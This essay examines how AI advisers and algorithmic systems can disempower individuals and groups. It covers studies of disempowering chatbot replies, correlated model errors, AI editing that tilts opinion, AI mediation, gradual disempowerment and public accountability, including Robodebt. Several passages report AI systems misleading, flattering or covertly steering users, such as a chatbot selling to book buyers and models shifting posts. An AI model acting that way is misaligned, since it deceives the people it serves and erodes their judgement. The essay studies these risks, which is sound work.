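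Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which people had apparently come to believe something false. The share fell below average only when people had acted or judged against their own values, often with signs of regret. Only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a different reply, but the pattern suggests that people give a chatbot lower ratings for misleading them only once they realise it has.

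Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training rewards disempowering replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited such replies, then chose among them using a preference model, which predicts the replies people would favour. This model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. The test gives no sign that ordinary training makes the problem much worse, but developers can't rely on that training to solve it.

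### When people choose to defer

Most people in these conversations asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or what to write to an ex-partner, and Claude told them. Arguably, they were exercising their autonomy, as a patient does when she asks her doctor to decide.

Sharma and colleagues agree that deference isn't harmful in itself. They think it disempowers someone only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit her values. They also don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. For example, a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS receiver still gets where he wants to go.

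This definition is about outcomes, so it would count Tomas, whose adviser is always right, as fully empowered as long as the advice fits his values. On Dworkin's account, he may still be losing autonomy, because he gets no practice at deciding. If the company behind the adviser changed it overnight, the definition would count Tomas as disempowered from the first bad recommendation, but his inability to notice would have developed over the years when the advice was good.

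Deferring to an adviser is an exercise of autonomy if a person has good reason to trust it, would notice if its advice became bad, and can stop relying on it. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint to her landlord, reads it, changes two sentences and decides for herself whether to send it meets all three conditions.

The experiments cast most doubt on whether people would notice being steered. Few of the book buyers saw that the chatbot was selling to them, and people trusted the flattering adviser more than the other one. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the right answers kept accepting advice from an adviser that was always wrong. People's satisfaction with a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that relying on it was a good choice.

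Noticing is harder still with questions of value. A driver who gets lost following a navigation app learns to distrust it. A woman who leaves her partner because a chatbot called him toxic may never learn whether the advice was bad, because she won't find out how staying would have gone. She has less reason to defer to the chatbot about her partner than about the route to the station, even if it sounds equally sure of both.

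None of these studies settles whether regular deference erodes people's judgement over months or years. Li and colleagues followed behaviour for five weeks and then relied on a survey three months later. Kalla's eight-week experiment measured political attitudes, and the 28-day study of emotional support measured whom people preferred to confide in. A better test would randomly assign people to use an adviser or not for a year, then give everyone the same unfamiliar decisions with some bad advice mixed in. If deference erodes judgement, the people who had used an adviser should catch less of the bad advice.

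## How collective decisions become opaque

A group often can't say whose advice it took, whereas a person who follows a chatbot's advice usually can. When Amina asked why she was going to lose £140 a month, everyone at the council answered honestly, but she still didn't learn the reason.

### Secrecy, missing skills and complexity

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity in software that classifies or ranks, such as spam filters and credit scoring. A company or government may keep the workings secret. The people concerned may lack the technical skill to understand them. The workings may also be hard for anyone to follow because of how machine-learning models work and the scale at which they operate.

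Each form of opacity needs a different remedy. The company that supplied the council's £31 million forecast could end the secrecy by publishing its model, and the council could hire someone able to read it. Neither step would remove the opacity caused by complexity. If the model uses 1,000 facts about the local housing market, those facts form 499,500 pairs, and the effect of one fact in a pair may depend on the other. An expert could change one fact at a time and rerun the model to see how the forecast changes, but any short list of reasons would only approximate what the model does. Some opacity that seems to come from complexity is due to the cost of testing the model, since nobody in Amina's city had paid for the extra runs.

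Groups can be opaque in a fourth way when their decisions don't follow from any reasons the group accepts or, in extreme cases, from any member's reasons. This can happen even if the group uses no software, keeps no secrets and consists entirely of experts.

### Decisions without a reason

Suppose the city makes a hardship payment to tenants who can't afford their rent and can't find a cheaper home nearby. Three officials vote on Amina's claim.

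| | Can't afford her rent | No cheaper home nearby | Should get the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official is consistent, but if the panel wrote to Amina with the majority view on each question, it would tell her that she meets both conditions and that it has rejected her claim. Publishing every vote would let her see how the panel reached that result, but it wouldn't give her a reason that the panel shares. Official B rejected her claim because he or she thought Amina could move, and official C because he or she thought Amina could afford to stay, and a majority of the panel disagrees with each of them.

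In one example, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Most think the danger is serious, most think the device would work, and most think the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase. If they vote on each claim and let the results settle the decision, they will buy a device that none of them thinks they should buy. This is an extreme case of what List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed the dilemma in courts with several judges.

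List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered every procedure that turns members' judgements into group judgements and meets three conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual judgements, as long as each member's own judgements are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- It gives every member the same weight.
- It treats every question alike, so that the group's answer to each depends only on how members answered that question, and always in the same way.

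No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgements will be complete and consistent and include everything they imply. The proof needs only two members and three linked questions, such as whether Amina meets the first condition, whether she meets the second and whether she meets both.

Groups therefore have to give something up. The panel could vote only on the two conditions and let those votes determine the payment. Amina would get her money and a coherent explanation, although two of the three officials think she shouldn't be paid. The panel could instead vote only on the payment, and refuse it without giving a collective reason. It could let the chair decide, but then the members would no longer be equal. Or it could accept only answers that more than two-thirds of members support. With three questions, that rule prevents contradictions, but in a panel of three it requires unanimity,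 which would leave every question open here.

The theorem proves that contradictions can arise, but it doesn't show that they are common. If each official were equally likely to reach any of the four combinations of answers to the two conditions, independently of the others, the pattern in the table would occur in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. Officials who discuss a claim first may agree more often than this assumes. Replacing the officials with three AI models would not remove the problem, because the proof doesn't depend on who or what is voting.

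### Voters who share an adviser

The result of a vote doesn't show how many people reached their own judgement. This matters because of a theorem the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter is right more than half the time, independently of the others. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards 100% as the group grows.

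Take 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time. A correct majority needs at least 51 of them, so the calculation adds up the chances of exactly 51 correct votes, exactly 52, and so on up to 101:

*chance of a correct majority = sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98*

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The group is right about 98% of the time, although each member is right only 60% of the time.

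Now suppose that 30 of them vote as one chatbot recommends, and the chatbot is also right 60% of the time. When it is right, it supplies 30 correct votes, and the group needs only 21 more from the other 71 voters, which is almost certain. When it is wrong, the group needs 51 correct votes from those 71, and the chance of that is about 2.6%. Overall:

*0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.026 ≈ 0.61*

Each voter is still right 60% of the time, but the group's accuracy falls from 98% to 61% because 30 of them make the same mistakes. If those 30 stayed at home, the remaining 71 would be right about 96% of the time.

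Even if the chatbot were right 90% of the time, raising the average voter's accuracy from 60% to 69%, the group would still be right only about 90% of the time. The chatbot would have to be right about 98% of the time just to make up for the voters' judgements it replaced.

These figures depend on some generous assumptions. The question must have a correct answer, which is clearer for "Will this policy raise rents?" than for "Is this policy fair?" The 30 must always follow the chatbot, and the other 71 must be equally competent and independent of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to one another may still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and ways of reasoning. If a lying witness fools one juror, he will probably fool others. So 98% was too high even without the chatbot, and the judgements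 it replaces may not have been fully independent.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, measured how much accuracy groups lose when their members' errors are not independent. Participants without AI were right 77.8% of the time. Groups of three would have reached 87.4% if their errors had been independent, but they reached only 82.1%. Other participants had AI help on the first 15 cases and then diagnosed the next 15 alone. On those later cases, individuals were right 87.7% of the time and groups 93.2%, closer to the 95.8% expected with independent errors. In a third condition, participants were also individually more accurate than those without AI, but shared errors lowered their groups' accuracy slightly more. AI help can therefore improve both individual and group judgement, at least when people learn from it and then decide for themselves.

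Consulting several chatbots is an obvious way to restore independence, but it may not add much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The average correlation between the errors of any two models was 0.77, while earlier research on people typically found between 0.1 and 0.3. A standard formula gives the number of independent advisers that a group is worth:

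*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2*

On that measure, three chatbots are worth little more than one. The models are now old, but newer ones won't necessarily differ more. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website, after ChatGPT's launch. But that test was too small to rule out a modest effect, and Metaculus users, who forecast better than the models did, had little reason to copy them.

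Shared errors also make agreement harder to interpret. If three independent advisers who are each right 60% of the time agree, they are right 77% of the time (0.6³ ÷ (0.6³ + 0.4³)). If all three are the same model under different names, they are still right only 60% of the time when they agree, so someone who sees only their votes may trust them too much. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that disagreement can mislead people too. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. People who see only the votes may distrust such a panel because it is divided, even though it is reliable.

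AI agents that work together face the same problem when they are copies of one model. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports that discussion made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of identical copies.

### Posts rewritten by AI

AI can also influence people who never consult it, by editing what they read from others. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute, combines measurements of this editing with a simulation of its effects. The measurements and the simulation deserve very different amounts of confidence.

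The researchers gave nine language models human-written posts and arguments on 13 disputed topics. They told the models to improve the posts, or turn the arguments into posts, while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Classification software then placed each text on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For the main analysis, the researchers kept only rewritten posts that stayed on the writer's side, since few people would publish a post that contradicted their own view.

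Most of the models shifted posts on most topics in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers used similar numbers of posts from each side, so if a model had only made the wording of every post bolder, the opposing shifts would have roughly cancelled out. A model's stated opinions also don't reliably predict its edits. The models expressed favourable views of atheism but tended to make posts about it less favourable.

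The main weakness is that software rather than people judged the texts. It classified about 87% of the original posts correctly, but it might count some feature of AI writing as a change of opinion when readers wouldn't. As a partial check, the researchers gave the models various political viewpoints, and the measured shifts were in the expected directions.

The simulation used the real connections among about 80,000 Twitter users, but their opinions were made up. In each round, a simulated user's opinion became a weighted average of her original opinion and the opinions in the posts she read. Some users' posts always went through the AI before anyone read them.

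A simplified case shows how the effect of a small edit can grow. Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a 100-point scale, gives 30% weight to their original opinion and 70% to what they read, and the AI adds 1 point to every post. After one round everyone is at 50.7 (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 51). They then write posts at 50.7, which the AI raises to 51.7, so the next round takes them to about 51.2. Opinions eventually settle at 52.3, a shift of 2.3 points. If people gave their original opinion only 10% weight, the shift would be 9 points.

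In the full simulation, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the AI's initial effect. The simplified case shows that such a figure depends heavily on how stubborn people are. The simulation also assumes that readers take an edited post as the writer's real view, and it leaves out news, rival influences and everything else outside the network. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that testing this would require a large study of real users. There is good evidence that AI editing can tilt posts, but the estimate of how far the tilt would spread comes only from a simulation.

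They also investigated the source of one such tilt. X, formerly Twitter, has a feature that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. The researchers recreated it and applied it to 78 old posts about abortion. Grok's comments backed pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines for Grok one at a time. Without the one about "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", the difference was no longer statistically significant. They could find this cause without understanding Grok's billions of weights, but only because X had published the guidelines.

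### Helping groups agree

AI can also help people reach decisions that they understand and accept. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. It is designed to write a statement that people with different views can all support.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how AI mediation works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes. Members see the leading statements, rank them and criticise the winner, and the system revises it. One question takes about 15 minutes. The method closely resembles the one that Hackenburg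 and colleagues used to make chatbots persuasive, but it selects the statement that the group is predicted to like best instead of the reply predicted to change one person's mind most.

According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), 5,734 UK residents took part in the experiments. People rated the machine's statements higher than human mediators' for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The machine's statements did not simply reflect the majority view, and those that incorporated people's criticisms gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

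The AI had a real but modest advantage over human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, where 50% would mean no preference. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the AI outperforms professional mediators. Tessler and colleagues see speed and scale as the AI's main benefits.

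*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes a more basic criticism from the scholar Volpe that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. People can accept a statement because it settles their disagreement or because it leaves the disagreement out. Tenants and landlords might both endorse "Housing support should be fair and affordable", but the council would learn nothing from this about the flat payment. The ratings for informativeness suggest that the machine's statements weren't generally that empty. Still, a council that wants to know how residents disagree may learn more from Pol.is, which groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements.

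The machine is also partly opaque, because the rankings it counts are predictions from a complex model. Anyone can check the rule for counting them, and a city could change that rule to give minorities more weight. Tessler and colleagues accept that the model's opacity could undermine the legitimacy of the result, and call for tools that continually check whether the system is treating participants fairly.

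Participants do have one important protection, because they read the statement made in their name and can object to it. People who respond to a government consultation usually have no such chance. In tests of Consult, the British government's tool, evaluators compared its themes with those chosen by reviewers, but did not ask respondents whether the themes captured what they had meant. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite earlier research that found political bias in AI summaries of diverse opinions, which is some reason to ask. A council could show a random sample of respondents the themes assigned to their submissions, ask what was missing, and publish the answers.

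Other researchers want to involve people less. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediation still requires participants to read, write and return as the discussion develops, so it explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. Many more people could then take part, at least in name. But a tenant whose representative had negotiated overnight might know as little about the outcome as Amina does about hers.

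### The threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and increasingly shape the decisions themselves. His argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) runs roughly as follows:

1. Public decisions are legitimate only if the people they bind can take part in making them and understand how they come about.
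2. Governments will rely more on algorithms, because algorithms often produce better results.
3. This makes it harder for people to take part and to understand.
4. So it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher modelled the argument on David Estlund's discussion of rule by experts. Estlund accepts that some people may judge political questions better than others, but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object. Software's competence may be less open to doubt, because anyone can compare its predictions with what happened. But Amina could know that a forecast is usually right without knowing why it counted against her.

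Premise 1 is too strong if it requires everyone to understand every decision. Few people can follow how a central bank sets interest rates, but most people don't consider the rates illegitimate. A weaker version of the premise fits this example better. It requires only that someone the public can question and replace understands the process well enough to correct it.

Premise 3 isn't always true. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Through repeated consultations, patients, doctors and other members of the public helped to write an algorithm that weighs ten factors and that people could understand. The process took 20 years, however, and few governments will spend that long on each piece of software. The premise is more plausible for complex models that officials buy ready-made.

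Danaher considers two responses and doubts that either will work. Governments could resist algorithms by keeping them out of some decisions, but they might then have to accept worse results. They could instead try to accommodate algorithms, for example by having people review them or by using technology to improve people's understanding, but he doubts that people could keep up.

The most common objection is that human committees are opaque too. The discursive dilemma can arise without computers, and people are often mistaken about their own reasons. Software even has some advantages, because researchers could delete one of Grok's guidelines and rerun Grok on the same posts, whereas nobody can remove one prejudice from an official and have him decide the same case afresh. Algorithms are therefore probably not replacing a transparent system.

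Despite this objection, replacing a committee with software can still make a difference. If 300 councils each have their own committee, their mistakes will vary, and a tenant can point out that the next town treats people like her better. If all 300 use the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and then she can't make that comparison. Committee members can also refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper. Even a very secretive ministry needs thousands of employees to cooperate.

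### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this last point to the whole of society. Unlike many warnings about AI, theirs doesn't require any system to rebel or even to malfunction. In outline, their argument is this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy and protest, and partly because these institutions need people's work and cooperation.
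2. AI will replace more and more of that work, because institutions that use it will outcompete those that don't.
3. Institutions that need people less will respond to them less.
4. A loss of influence in one area makes losses elsewhere more likely. Companies that grow rich without employees, for example, can use their money to influence the law.
5. So people could gradually lose control over their future, perhaps permanently.

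A government that raises most of its revenue from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it relied on taxing a few AI companies instead, it would have less reason to do so. Some states funded mainly by oil already neglect or repress their citizens.

Norway is an obvious counterexample to premise 3, since it has a lot of oil and a responsive government. Pensioners are another, because they do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. The premise is too simple, since strong institutions can protect people whose work nobody needs. A defender could reply that these institutions depend on people. Norway's election results take effect because officials, police and soldiers respect them, and if AI systems did those jobs, whoever controlled the systems could more easily ignore a vote. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the danger depend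 on who controls the AI, which is a more familiar political problem than a slow drift that nobody chose.

Another objection is that AI could make people more powerful. A tenant with a good AI adviser could find the weak points in a council's forecast in minutes, and tools like the Habermas Machine could help thousands of tenants agree on a demand. If such systems really served their users, they would also warn users that they were losing influence. But a warning may not be enough, because a firm that keeps its human staff on principle may go bankrupt, and a country that slows down may fall behind its rivals, even if everyone would prefer to slow down together.

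Premise 5 needs the most support. Societies have lost and regained control of powerful institutions before, so a long decline in people's influence need not be permanent. It would be permanent only if people lost the means to reverse it before they saw the need to, and neither history nor any experiment shows how likely that is. The argument is a good reason to watch whether institutions still depend on people, but it does little to support predicting a catastrophe.

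Opacity would make such a decline harder to reverse. Voters can remove a council that harms them only if they can tell its decisions caused the harm. If rents rise after 300 councils have followed the same forecast, voters may not know whether to blame the forecast, the councils or the housing market.

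## Who answers for a decision no one can trace

Voters can insist that someone answer for a rise in their rents even if they can't tell whether the forecast, the councils or the housing market caused it. Answering for a decision is different from causing it, deserving blame for it or owing compensation for it, and opacity interferes with some of these much more than others.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

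*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine or a prison sentence to an uncomfortable appearance in front of television cameras. The forum doesn't have to impose these consequences itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can't punish anyone, but a parliament can act on their findings.

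By this definition, nobody held the council to account when Amina asked about her benefit. She could ask questions and got explanations, but her opinion of the answers had no consequences for anyone. Publishing every document wouldn't have been enough, because Bovens treats openness as only a precondition of accountability. A particular body must also examine the information. The consultation doesn't count either, since residents gave their views before the decision and accountability comes afterwards.

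Causal responsibility requires only a contribution to the result. The official who approved the software's fourteen themes contributed to the decision even if he did his job perfectly. Blame also requires a fault, such as carelessness or dishonesty. Legal liability determines who must pay or be punished, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook the duty to answer. A minister must answer for the errors of clerks she has never met, even if she deserves no blame.

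Opacity mainly prevents explanation. If the company behind the £31 million forecast can't say what produced the figure, it can't usefully answer the forum's questions, and the forum has little basis for judgement. Consequences are still possible, because a court can award compensation for a wrong forecast without knowing why it was wrong, and voters can remove the council. But the consequences may fall on the wrong people, and nobody learns what to fix.

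A forum can also ask why the council relied on a forecast it couldn't explain. Amina's council could have paid for more runs of the model but didn't, and the people who made that choice can explain it even if nobody can explain the forecast.

### The problem of many hands

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes how hard it is to hold any one official responsible for a decision when many contributed to it. Some of them may have left by the time the decision goes wrong. Bovens writes that the conduct of organisations often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

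He lists four ways for a forum to respond. It can hold the organisation to account, make the person at the top answer for everyone, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. Thompson rejected blaming either the person at the top or everyone, because doing so ignores what people did. He argued for judging individuals by whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

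Causation is awkward to apply to groups. A person usually counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without their action. Amina's committee split five to four, so each of the five supporters counts as a cause. If the vote had been seven to two, nobody would be responsible by this test, because the proposal would have succeeded without any one of the seven.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, avoids this by counting an action as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other actions that were enough on their own. Without the two surplus votes, each of the remaining five would have been needed. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" for a similar reason. If it excused one official, it would excuse all the others too, and no one would count as having done it.

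Ignorance excuses an official only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An oil executive can be responsible for a skipped safety check if he should have known such mistakes were likely when crews had strong incentives to work fast, even if he didn't foresee which crew would skip which check. The same reasoning applies to an official who knows that a software system makes a certain kind of mistake but can't predict the next one.

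Thompson accepts that even after a forum has found everyone who made a mistake, their faults may add up to much less than the harm. He suggests putting named people in charge of finding and fixing flaws in how the organisation works, so that in future it will be clear who failed. He admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more people. They need to be independent, but they also need inside knowledge, which often comes from friendships with the people they oversee.

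### Bugs, scapegoats and the nearest human

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers were making it harder to hold anyone to account. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to the four barriers she identified and explains what each one hides.

| Barrier | Typical excuse | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | "Dozens of people worked on it" | Who caused the harm |
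| Bugs | "All software has faults" | Whether someone was careless |
| Computer as scapegoat | "The system refused your claim" | The people who should answer |
| Ownership without liability | "The licence excludes all damages" | Nothing, but it frees the owner from answering |

Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies these barriers to a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, the manufacturer, hospital staff and regulators all had some part in its use, so each could use the many-hands excuse. Someone could still be to blame despite the software fault, because people had decided how thoroughly to test the machine and how to respond to the first complaints.

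Machine learning strengthens the excuse about bugs. With ordinary software, developers can often point to a line of code that does something they didn't intend. A model that misjudges 3% of cases may contain no such line, and its developers may have expected errors at about that rate. They can then describe every harmful error as normal performance.

When a machine's designers aren't blamed for a failure, its operator can be blamed instead. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that they protect the technology and the people behind it at their own expense.

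Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. After a relief valve jammed open, operators misread what was happening and shut off the pumps supplying emergency cooling water. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level the operators needed, although the automatic system received that information. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filter that set off the accident.

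Elish's other cases include the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. When she wrote, the safety driver faced possible charges. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The outcome only partly fits Elish's account, because crash investigators concluded that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety practices, so the driver could be at fault and still carry blame that others should share.

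Elish chose these few famous accidents because they illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how often it occurs. But they are a reason to distrust arrangements in which a person formally approves what software proposes but has neither the time nor the power to reject it. In November 2026, Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* ("Concerns about the risks of AI taking part in administrative decisions") described an Australian government tool that sets the level of home care for older people. The tool often underestimates their needs, according to the Centre for Public Integrity, a research body. The assessors who use it are not allowed to correct the result, even though an angry family will probably complain to them.

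### The responsibility-gap argument

In these cases somebody had enough knowledge and control to do better. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with machines that learn, there may be nobody who did. His argument can be set out like this:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. When a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its operator can foresee and control what it will do.
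3. Some of the harm that such machines cause calls for blame.
4. So there will be harms for which blame is due but nobody deserves it.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap. Many current models don't fit his description exactly, since their weights stay fixed during use. But developers can't predict every reply from a fixed model either, so premise 2 doesn't depend on continuous learning.

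The argument is about a gap in blame. Other philosophers have since distinguished this gap from three related ones, in which people can't explain their actions to those affected, public bodies can't get an account of a decision, or nobody feels obliged to prevent the harm. A council could have any one of these problems without the others.

### Objections and replies

The most direct objection to premise 2 is that deployers accept foreseeable risks. Suppose a council uses a model to decide 10,000 benefit claims, and tests have shown that it gets 3% wrong. The council can't tell which tenants will suffer, but it can expect about 300 errors. If it makes no arrangements to find and correct them, then, like Thompson's oil executive, it can't plead ignorance when Amina turns out to be one of the 300.

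A defender of Matthias can reply that accepting a risk isn't always a fault. Surgeons know that some of their patients will die, and nobody blames them for operating carefully on someone who needed it. Suppose the council tested the model well, offered quick appeals and made fewer errors with the model than its staff used to make without it. It would then have done nothing wrong, although 300 tenants lost money.

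That reply protects premise 2 but weakens premise 3. If everyone took reasonable care, the errors look like accidents, which may call for compensation but not for blame. Peter Königs made a related challenge in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that believers in the gap haven't made clear when it arises or why it would be so bad if it did.

The best answer comes from comparing the machine with the person it replaced. An official who refused claims from tenants of one nationality would deserve severe blame. If a model learns to do the same, the tenants suffer the same treatment, but the people who installed it may be guilty only of skipping a test. Some blame remains, but less than the wrong seems to deserve. This shortfall is more plausible than a complete gap. It closely resembles the remainder that Thompson found in ordinary organisations, so learning machines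 did not create it, though they may make it larger.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard objects that responsibility takes several forms. People can ask whether an action reflects someone's character, demand reasons for it, or respond with anger and sanctions, and when one of these is inappropriate, another may still be appropriate. Tigard thinks some of these practices could extend to the machines. Correcting a faulty model can prevent a repeat of the harm, which is one purpose of punishment, but it doesn't give a harmed tenant anyone who can understand her complaint. His argument works better for the people around the machine, who can give reasons for using it even when they don't deserve blame for the result.

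Philip Pettit would blame the organisation. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), he argued that a group can be responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options and has enough control to act on its judgement. A council meets these conditions as well as most people do. The discursive dilemma shows that a group's judgement can differ from every member's, so the group may be at fault when no member is. Pettit also warned that if only individuals could be responsible, people could organise themselves so that nobody was responsible.

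Thompson accepts fining organisations but objects to blaming only them. The individuals who made the mistakes may then escape blame, while other members, shareholders or taxpayers bear the cost. This problem is especially serious with public bodies. If Amina wins compensation from her council, she and her neighbours will help pay for it.

The responsibility-gap argument is therefore strongest as an explanation of why blame may fall short of the harm. It doesn't show that nobody can be accountable or liable, because a legislature can decide in advance who must explain a system's decisions and who must pay for its errors. Two government scandals provide some evidence about whether institutions use that power.

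### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Jones reports in *Fearful and forceless* that the scheme unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, an average of about A$4,000 each.

The software compared benefit records with tax records. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only their annual income. If someone didn't supply other evidence, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

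In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights, she earns nothing and correctly receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The system averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she was unemployed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, someone earning A$1,000 is entitled to only A$50. The system would therefore calculate 13 overpayments of A$450, a debt of A$5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

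Officials devised the scheme, Scott Morrison took it forward as social services minister, and Cabinet approved it for the 2015–16 budget. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging wasn't lawful without a change in legislation. The *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Australia's corruption watchdog, found serious corrupt conduct by two officials and cleared four other people. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department's staff while they were preparing the submission to Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme.

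The government stopped using averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. Holding people to account took much longer:

- In 2021 a court approved a settlement in which the government repaid or cancelled the debts and added A$112 million in compensation. It agreed to pay another A$475 million in 2025.
- In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, published a 990-page report. According to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*, it called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and referred people to other bodies for investigation.
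- In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached their code of conduct. It could not impose penalties on those who had left.
- In March 2026 NACC published its findings, but it referred nobody for prosecution.

Morrison was among those NACC cleared. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports the commission's conclusion that he failed to realise the advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments. Under Thompson's test for ignorance, the question would be whether a minister should have checked that a plan to recover so much money was legal.

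The two officials escaped prosecution because criminal courts can't use some of the most important admissions made to NACC, and the other evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. NACC's power to make witnesses answer its questions therefore helped explain what happened but made punishment harder. There is good reason for this rule, because people will say more if their answers can't convict them. But Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, whose bank account the government took A$11,500 from without warning in 2017, called the decision not to pursue charges "grossly disappointing".

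Having several forums also caused problems. In June 2024, NACC refused to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that it refused because the Royal Commission had already explored the facts and because the Public Service Commission could impose sanctions while NACC could not. NACC began an investigation only in April 2025, after its inspector had criticised how it reached the decision to refuse. Bovens uses the term "problem of many eyes" for cases where an actor answers to several forums that apply different standards. Here, each forum could also leave part of the job to another.

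The NACC held its hearings in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* argues that public hearings have not stopped a similar body in New South Wales from getting politicians convicted. It is an opinion piece, but it raises a fair point about whom officials answer to. Victims could read the conclusions but couldn't hear officials being questioned.

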